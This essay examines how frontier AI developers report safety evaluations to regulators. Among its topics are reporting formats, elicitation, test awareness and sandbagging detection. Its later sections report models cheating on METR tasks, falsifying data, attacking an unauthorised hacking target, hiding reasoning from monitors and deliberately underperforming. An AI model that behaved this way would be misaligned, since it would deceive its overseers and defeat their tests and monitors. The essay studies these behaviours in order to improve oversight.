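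The most detailed proposal for reporting such results is STREAM, a standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat behind each test, how its makers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model and any human participants scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Outsiders can score a report even if its developer never agreed to the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three model reports published before the standard existed.

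For full credit, a developer must state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them, because the test is multiple-choice and probably much easier than real laboratory work. A model with expert skills would rarely fail such a test, so a low score should greatly lower the regulator's estimate of the risk.

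STREAM also has criteria covering the number of test runs, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and notable disagreements over what the results meant. A developer whose safety staff had argued against release could not easily satisfy the last criterion with the same sentence as a developer whose staff all agreed.

A margin means little, however, if the developer can choose the threshold. One company might set its threshold at helping a novice with any major step in making a known pathogen, while another sets it at guiding the novice through every step. The same model could cross the first threshold but not the second. SB 53 gives every company the same definition of catastrophic risk but lets each set its own capability thresholds.

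The remedy is for a regulator or standards body to write a definition that all developers must use. STREAM is a partial remedy, since it requires developers to describe the attacker, the type of weapon and the abilities that worry them. One sample answer describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. These descriptions let readers see when two companies mean different things, but each company still chooses its own definition.

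A poor definition, once fixed, could remain in use after it stops being useful. California chose not to prescribe tests because of the same danger. A regulator could limit this risk by requiring companies to report results against both a common definition and their own. Biology is probably the best place to start, because McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement about thresholds there than in many other fields.

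### Free prose and selected results

"Human oversight" could describe engineers who check every line of code a model writes, or one engineer who glances at a weekly sample. A numerical field requires an answer that depends on the facts. For example, the regulator could ask how many changes models made to training code last quarter, and how many of those an expert reviewed. The regulator needs both numbers, because a company that reviewed 500 changes out of 520 and one that reviewed 500 out of 20,000 could both report "500 expert reviews".

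Fields also expose gaps that a reader of prose might miss. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short table for each model. Developers would list the languages they tested, then each ability with its benchmark, scoring method, prompting method and result. Separate fields cover safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders. The researchers filled in example cards themselves, and their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has eleven rows of capability scores and "N.A" in every safety field.

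A reader still can't tell from a blank like this whether the developer skipped the test or withheld the result. Dye's work on managers who stay silent suggests that companies with bad news benefit from this doubt. A better field would make the developer choose among "not run", "run but withheld" and "not applicable".

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, spares developers most of the form-filling by using software to collect published test results and flag what is missing. The software shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different sources used comparable methods. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark. The developers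 had supplied none of these settings, and the outsiders had supplied an average of 16.6%.

These figures cover all kinds of AI benchmarks, so they don't specifically measure the quality of safety reports, but they suggest that developers rarely volunteer such details. The details can matter. Ghosh and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement.

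No field can reveal a test that the developer leaves out of the report. In an earlier example, a developer ran 20 tests and reported three passes, from which the regulator learned nothing. A rule could instead require the developer to file a list of the 20 tests beforehand and then account for each one, including any that were failed or abandoned. On the same assumptions (a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and a risky one 50%), a safe model would pass about 18 tests and a risky one about 10. If the tests were independent, a report of 18 passes would lower the regulator's estimated probability that the model is risky from 20% to less than 0.1%.

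Developers can also be selective within a test. They may use only some of a benchmark's questions, change the scoring, or test the model only with safeguards switched on, which hides what an attacker could do after getting around them. Developers must disclose all of these choices to earn full credit under STREAM. But most of STREAM's criteria apply separately to each test in a report, so a developer could meet them while leaving out a test with unwelcome results.

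Social scientists deal with this problem through preregistration, which means filing a study's plan before collecting the data. It is still uncommon in AI testing. Evaluation Cards includes a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and Ghosh and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks they examined. Preregistration wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a developer could try out tests informally and then preregister only the ones it expected to pass. A regulator could limit this by choosing some of the tests.

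### Redactions and revised frameworks

A regulator could have an outside reader see the full text and state whether anything removed would change the report's conclusion, instead of relying on the developer's own justification for its redactions, which could be "for security reasons" in every case. If the developer had removed a damaging result, an honest reader would not say that the redactions made no difference to the conclusion.

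In STREAM's version of this idea, developers lose no credit for leaving out hazardous details if they confirm that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, which then adds its own statement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed redacted reports in a similar way. The reviewer's statement has to address the report's conclusion, though, because "We have reviewed the omitted material" would be true whatever the material contained.

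A developer can also redact a passage without making it useless. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a test question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but show the number of steps, their approximate word count, and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile. An expert could judge from this how demanding the test was without learning anything that would help an attacker.

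Framework revisions can hide a change in risk even when every report includes a score. Suppose a developer had a biology threshold of 50% in June and raised it to 60% in August. A model that scores 58% in September is below the new threshold but would have crossed the old one. The developer could write "We updated our framework" both for this change and for a spelling correction. Outsiders who compared successive frameworks have found changes that developers did not announce.

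A regulator could require developers to list each change with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for it. The developer should also state whether any current model would have had a different result under the old wording. Software engineers already keep similar records of security flaws. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, would give AI safety hazards standard identifiers so that users could see which ones a developer had fixed. If regulators numbered the thresholds in a framework in the same way, deleting one would leave a visible gap in the numbering.

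### Who ran the test

The sentence "Outside experts tested the model and found no serious risk" might describe a month's work with full access or two days of typing questions into the public version. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report state who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. They also propose that report writers justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and explain what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

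Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how testers were selected and paid. None of the reports stated when its findings would expire. Without these facts, a regulator can't tell whether the testers were likely to find a serious danger if one existed.

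### The invented summary, rewritten in fields

Few researchers have specified what developers should report about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains a table of questions about the capabilities and uses of a company's internal models, the safeguards around them and the company's rules for them. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. The researchers intend them for public documents and for the confidential summaries that California requires and New York will require.

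The table below applies their questions and the other designs to two invented companies. Company A is fairly safe and Company B is not. Either company could have sent the summary at the start of this section.

| Field | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology test: correct answers out of 48, with 95% interval (threshold: 60%) | 10 (12% to 34%) | 28 (44% to 71%) |
| Changes to thresholds since the last report | None | Biology threshold raised from 50% to 60% |
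| Tests listed in advance, completed and abandoned | 12, 12 and 0 | 12, 8 and 4 |
| Cyberattack tasks completed out of 100 | Best internal model: 41. Best public model: 38 | Best internal model: 71. Best public model: 38 |
| Longest routine run without human steering | 40 minutes | 3 days |
| Model-written changes to training code that an expert reviewed | 4,750 of 5,000 | 1,550 of 5,000 |
| Hidden flaws that staff planted in code as a test, and reviewers caught | 188 of 200 | 12 of 20, after which staff stopped the test |
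| Outside reader: would the omitted material change the conclusion? | No | Possibly |
| Safeguards in use | Monitoring, activity logs, human approval of some actions | Monitoring, activity logs, human approval of some actions |
| Forbidden uses | Models may not alter their own weights | Models may not alter their own weights |

The companies' entries differ in the first eight fields and are identical in the last two. A company can easily have a monitoring system that rarely catches anything, or a rule that nobody enforces. Lists of safeguards and policies therefore tend to look the same across companies, and a regulator learns more by asking how well a safeguard worked when someone tried to defeat it.

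This is a reason to doubt part of the shortlist that Charnock and colleagues recommend. They pick out four questions as offering large benefits at little cost or risk to companies: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, which safeguards are in place, and which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond. The first two questions would separate Company A from Company B, but both companies could easily give the same answers to the other two. Charnock and colleagues' full table includes a question about stress tests of safeguards, which probably belongs on the shortlist.

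Even one good field can be informative. Suppose 80% of safe companies would report expert review of at least nine in ten changes, but only 30% of unsafe ones would. A regulator who starts with a 20% estimate that a company is unsafe should lower it to 8.6% if the company reports that much review and raise it to 47% if it reports less. She won't know the true percentages, but if every company fills in the same field each quarter, she can at least see which companies are unusual and which are changing.

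The official can't reach a conclusion from the fields alone. Company B might let its model run for three days because engineers have cut it off from every important system, but a table doesn't show whether one fact explains the other.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument for a stated claim about safety. The writer breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so that a reader can look for the weakest step.

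Suppose both companies want to claim that staff would notice if a model hid a flaw in its successor's training code. They would need to show at least three things: experts review nearly all changes to the code, reviewers catch nearly all hidden flaws, and models have no other way to alter the code. At Company A, experts review 95% of changes and caught 94% of the planted flaws, so they would catch a flaw in a randomly chosen change about 89% of the time. At Company B, experts review 31% of changes and caught 60% of the planted flaws, so they would catch such a flaw about 19% of the time.

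Company B can't support the claim, so it must either weaken the claim or leave a visible gap in its argument. Company A must also claim less than it might like, because a model trying to hide a flaw could target the 5% of changes that nobody reviews. A rating of "low" would have hidden both problems.

Safety cases could also determine when a company has to report. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal by Delaney and others that developers update their reports whenever something invalidates the previous safety case, and write more when the risk has grown more. In a quarter when nothing did, the developer would mostly reaffirm the old argument. This would save work, but any company could report that nothing has changed. The developer should at least repeat the main figures, so that the regulator can see whether they have changed.

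Safety cases also have a weakness that fields don't share. The company writes the argument and knows what conclusion it wants, so it may collect supporting evidence and stop looking for problems. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft missed serious dangers before a fatal crash in 2006. A regulator who receives a safety case needs someone able to argue against it.

| Format | Subject | Main help to the regulator | What the developer can still choose |
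|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmark tests | Scores with margins, test methods, statements about omitted details | Which tests to report and where to set thresholds |
| Audit Cards | Any evaluation of a model | Testers' identity, access and independence | Whom to hire and how much access to give |
| EvalCards | One model's main scores | Visible blanks, including for safety tests | Which tests to run |
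| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Missing settings and conflicting scores | What to publish |
| Charnock and colleagues' table | Models in sensitive internal use | Facts about abilities, autonomy and review | How much detail to give, and to whom |
| Safety case | One claim about risk | The reasoning from evidence to conclusion | The claim and the argument |

### Objections to detailed formats

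The most obvious worry is that companies will learn to fill in templates without testing their models any better, and the designers of these formats largely concede this. Ghosh and colleagues say the completeness score in Evaluation Cards measures "adequacy not rigor". McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply with STREAM even if its evaluations are highly flawed. Staufer and colleagues would have given full marks for review to a report that said nobody had reviewed the work and justified the omission.

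McCaslin and colleagues reply that a complete report lets others find the flaws. They also tried to prevent superficial compliance by asking for specifics. For instance, they ask what experience the question-writers had, rather than whether the report describes how developers built the test. This is a good defence if experts read the answers, but a poor one if the regulator only counts them. Company A and Company B both filled in all ten fields, so they would get the same score for completeness. An agency that rewarded companies for complete forms would bring back the pooling that the fields are meant to prevent.

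Companies also object, with good reason, that detailed reports could help attackers and rivals. A description of a monitoring system might show a thief, or a misbehaving model, how to avoid it. Charnock and colleagues add that competitors might speed up their own research if a company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research. They suggest publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. If timing is the problem, a company could tell regulators first and publish after a short delay.

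Some developers already publish facts of this kind. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misbehaviour before wide internal use, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for vagueness in California's internal-use summaries because they are already confidential. Knowing the share of code changes that an expert reviewed would also be of little use to a thief.

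Embarrassment is harder to deal with. Confidentiality protects a company from bad publicity, but as Charnock and colleagues admit, it can't stop the regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. They also warn that companies might examine themselves less closely to avoid having bad findings to report. This is harder to do when the report has a field for whether the company ran a particular test, because a company that didn't run it has to say so.

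A small agency may struggle to use all this detail. In interviews, experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time or technical training and tend to read evaluation reports for the main points. Ghosh and colleagues designed a plain-language view of each result for such readers. Instead of the technical view's list of missing settings, readers see a note that nobody documented how testers prompted the model. One person Ghosh and colleagues interviewed called the time saved "huge", but the researchers have not yet tested the system's usability systematically.

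Well-chosen fields should take an official less time to read than prose, because she can compare ten companies' answers in one column. Long templates lose this advantage, and an agency with three analysts would do better with ten fields that distinguish between companies than with a hundred that don't. Reporting also burdens companies. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and estimate that a few sentences would satisfy many of their criteria. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of internal-use reports to come from setting up the process, but did not measure this.

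The broadest criticism comes from *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examines laws that make developers describe their training data, rather than safety reports. It identifies three "disclosure fallacies": lawmakers assume that the information they require will serve their purpose, that companies will report it accurately, and that reporting it will change how companies behave.

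California's training-data law, for instance, requires developers to publish a general summary of their datasets. A writer who wants to know whether a company used her book would need to search the dataset itself, which the law doesn't let her do. SB 53 has a similar gap between purpose and content. It requires internal-use summaries in order to inform the state about catastrophic risk, but a company could comply by sending the five sentences at the start of this section.

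Their evidence on accuracy is more troubling, because it comes from nutrition labels, which have the standard numerical fields that reformers want for AI. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found from random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later gave up on random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food is much easier to test than an AI company's internal records.

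Better formats solve only part of the problem. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" is so vague that a company using it can hardly be lying. If a form requires a number instead, such as "4,750 of 5,000", a dangerous company has to either admit its problems or lie about them. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since their reports create a written record that could later be used against them. This seems optimistic when nobody outside the company can check the figures and the fines are as small as SB 53's.

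Penalties can also distort reports in the opposite direction. After the United States began requiring labels for sesame, companies listed it as an ingredient in more products. Shen and colleagues explain that companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting sesame than for leaving it out. People with an allergy can't rely on the label to choose food if it appears on products with and without sesame. AI developers could protect themselves in the same way by writing in every report that they "cannot rule out" serious harm. A field for the actual score would make this harder, because the report would still show whether a model got 10 or 28 answers correct, however cautious the wording.

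Much of what Shen and colleagues write about changing companies' behaviour concerns consumers, who may not understand a disclosure or may have no better product to switch to. A regulator can act on a report directly, but only if she knows what she would do with the answers. She could announce, for example, that she will question any company whose experts review fewer than half of the changes to its training code, and ask for an outside test if the company can't explain why. Without such a plan, she will respond to Company B's figure of 1,550 out of 5,000 in the same way as to Company A's 4,750.

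## What safety evaluations can support in a report

Company A's score of 10 correct answers out of 48 supports the claim that its model would not help someone make a biological weapon only if three assumptions hold: testers drew out everything the model could do, the questions measured the skills an attacker needs, and the model behaves the same way outside the test. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a dangerous model could get the same score, and its developer could report that score in good faith.

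The assumptions are becoming less likely to hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warns that developers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result.

### Scores that understate a model

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for instance with better prompts, tools or extra training. Suppose a dangerous model would score below the threshold 10% of the time with thorough elicitation but 60% of the time with hurried elicitation, while a safe model would do so 95% of the time with either. If a regulator initially puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%, a score below the threshold should lower that estimate to 2.6% after the thorough test, but only to 13.6% after the hurried one.

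Hurried tests are common. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. A voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all its capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting, training or time might have revealed greater capabilities.

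Safety training can also lower a score, since a model may refuse to answer a question it could have got right. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra therefore gave 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasions, and 6 wrong answers. If Astra knew the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused or evaded, its real ability was at the warning level.

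OpenAI published both figures and applied its safeguards for high biological capability. The 90% probably overstates Astra's capability, because it counts every refusal as a correct answer. But a regulator given only the 63% could not have distinguished Astra from a less capable model that never refused.

### Tests that miss the danger

A test can also be so easy that both safe and unsafe models pass it. The Astra system card gives an example involving attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's own test. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, used a set of 1,810 and estimated that 8.5% would succeed if the attacker had 15 attempts. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think OpenAI had nearly solved the problem.

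Some tests measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

Small changes in a test's instructions can matter as much as the choice of test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. A developer could truthfully put either figure in a report. To interpret it, the regulator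 would need to know how clearly real users write their instructions.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

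METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
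|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts the test |

Each method has problems. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

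A developer that published only the 11.3-hour figure would have followed the standard method and written nothing false. Its readers would have concluded, as Transformer notes, that the model was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, without knowing that another defensible way of counting gave a figure six times as high.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. A safety report that cited the time horizon as proof that the model was below the threshold would therefore have cited the wrong evidence.

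The method has worked better on other models. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough to help support METR's judgement that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers usually measure this "evaluation awareness" by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A year later, in different tests, Apollo found rates of 41.1% and 50.6% for GPT-6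 Astra at its two highest reasoning settings.

In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Despite this drop, OpenAI's system card includes Apollo's warning that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period lasted only three days.

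OpenAI partly addressed this worry by simulating how Astra and Sol would have continued 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra also mentioned that it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of test awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though they may also have recognised tests without saying so.

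A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly identified them as fake, the 12% figure would overstate the danger. AISI is running further experiments to test this.

All of these measurements depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought, which is becoming a less reliable source. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The company added that these findings came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in several tests, but they are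 less useful against deliberate underperformance, where a poor answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes in the system card that it probably could not catch this reliably if Astra tried to do it covertly.

According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts were more worried that other companies would copy a new architecture OpenAI had used in Astra and develop it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

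In its June evaluation, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also detect something worse. If a later model had far fewer visible faults, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

Astra fits that description because it has fewer visible faults and its reasoning is less revealing. This doesn't show that it is hiding anything. OpenAI attributes the fewer faults to better training, and it built several of its tests after that training ended, so Astra could not have been trained on them. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the 54,218 coding tasks by judging the models' chains of thought. A regulator who reads that serious flags have halved should ask how much of the drop could be due to less revealing chains of thought.

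### From "we did not observe it" to "it is absent"

If testers run a model 1,000 times independently and see no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 0.3%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of runs. At that rate, the model would fail 3,000 times a day if customers used it a million times a day.

Even this limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo also ran a version of its data task in which the prompt explained the harm false data would do. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit at 0.015%. Without the explanation, the rate was 0.17%, about eleven times that limit. If Apollo had run only the version with the explanation, it would have reported a precise rate of zero, which would have misled readers about how Astra behaves without the explanation.

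OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the system card that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". Six days after the release, it revised the card to say more about such limitations.

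Behavioural tests observe only a model's outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests, however well designed, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. If every model with a hidden objective would conceal it successfully, the regulator would learn nothing about hidden objectives from a clean record.

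Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the check behind it or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it, though the claim may still be true. They use "audit gap" for the difference between the model access needed to verify the claims a law relies on and the access that independent checkers have.

They accept behavioural tests as evidence for other claims. The table sets their verdicts beside invented examples of safety-report sentences, though they give no separate verdict on the one about the biology threshold.

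| Sentence in a report | Are behavioural tests enough, according to Seth and Sankarapu? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can find unknown software flaws" | Yes | It may have cheated or seen the answers in training |
| "Error rates for the two groups of users differ by less than two points" | Yes | The test cases may not resemble real use |
| "The model is below our biology threshold" | No separate verdict | Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance |
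| "The model has no hidden objective" | No | A model that conceals one can leave the same record |
| "The model does not deceive users" | No | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |

The missing verdict matters because reports often depend on such a verdict to reassure readers. Seth and Sankarapu say that tests are often adequate for "narrow capability bounds", but they list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that tests cannot verify. A biology threshold could fit either description.

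Defenders of testing can reply that many of regulators' questions are about capabilities, such as the help with weapons and the cyberattacks in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. When a test shows that a model can do these things, nobody needs to look for hidden motives. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity is evidence of this kind. Tests can also support a narrow claim that a model falls below a capability threshold, if elicitation is good and the margin is wide. The reply is weaker for the part of SB 53's definition about models evading their developers' control, because that depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do.

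Tests can also provide evidence about hidden objectives, but they cannot prove that a model has none. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If testing would expose 70% of such models, finding none should lower her estimate to 1.6%, but if it would expose only 5% of them, her estimate should fall only to 4.8%. Nobody knows the true detection rate, although blind exercises with planted flaws can help to estimate it.

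Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks to further very long-term goals. He also thinks it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings.

Seth and Sankarapu object that aviation and medical-device regulators can rely on the argument from probability partly because engineers understand how those products fail and physics or chemistry limits their operating conditions. Frontier AI does not yet have comparable limits. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but the regulator still has to make some estimate, and a clean record from demanding tests should count for more than no tests.

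The paper's survey of laws is less convincing than its logic. It codes 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks by whether outsiders could verify the claims involved, but checks only four against the primary text. The paper acknowledges that the coding mixes description with judgements about what checkers ought to be able to obtain. Even the entry for SB 53, one of the four checked, has problems. It lists the same level of access as the entry for the EU AI Act's article on the riskiest general-purpose models, but rates the gap as more severe. It also says SB 53 has no civil penalties, although the law allows fines.

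SB 53 doesn't require a developer to state that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer the need for that statement from what they think would make a transparency report meaningful. They concede that some lawmakers may have deliberately asked for a sound process rather than a verified result.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". If evaluators could detect it reliably, a low score would be much better evidence that a capability was absent. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can currently detect it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator.

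A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, while coin flips would have got an average of 2.5 right.

However, extra training on a single worked example of a correct answer was enough to restore both sandbagging models to full performance. The training sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so the evaluators couldn't treat a rise as proof of sandbagging. A regulator may not need that proof, because she wants to know what the model can do. She could ask for its scores before and after such training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

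The researchers also warn against relying on it too much. Models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform because of their own goals. The tests all had clear right answers, and the researchers had too few models to estimate error rates.

Another approach is to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the answers themselves. A person who guesses on a test of 48 four-option questions will get about 12 right. If they get only three right, they probably know the answers and are avoiding them, because guessing produces such a low score less than once in 1,000 attempts. Neuropsychologists use this principle to catch patients who fake an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead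 of avoiding the right answers, so the method did not work as hoped.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats that preference for certain answer positions as a possible warning sign in itself. In the earlier experiment, one small model put 58% of its answers in just two positions. A frontier model might sandbag without showing such an obvious pattern.

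### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's outputs can mislead, evaluators could examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that checks those numbers for a particular pattern, such as one associated with deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

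Those error rates are impressive, but they would still produce many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest responses, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. That might be acceptable if staff could investigate every flag, but a developer could not report the number of flags as the number of deceptive responses.

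Probes also performed worse when someone was trying to confuse the evaluators. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, they correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but unusual behavior in other models caused false alarms. Bengio and colleagues caution more generally that current methods for explaining a model's internal workings require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

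Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial in which developers would support each claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment showing which internal components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would set minimum standards in advance, repeat the work on secure computers, and publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. They consider probes feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The full set of checks is not yet feasible for the largest models, which are the main focus of laws like SB 53.

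The objection Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that a probe might give the same result every time without measuring the property that matters for safety. They hope that agreement among the three kinds of evidence would make this less likely. Independent verifiers also lack the access they would need to models' internals, and current laws do not provide it. If the trial fails to produce reproducible evidence, Seth and Sankarapu propose that governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

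## Incident reports and what silence means

Developers file incident reports only after something has gone wrong, so most of the time regulators receive no reports from either safe or dangerous companies. A company that files no reports may have had no incidents, or its staff may have missed them or decided that the law didn't cover them.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

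SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the text reproduced by AGORA.

| Event | What must follow for it to count |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm that results from it |
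| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

If a thief copied a model's weights and sold them to a hostile government, the developer would not have to report it under the theft category unless someone died or was injured as a result. The act's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which also covers thefts that cause only property damage.

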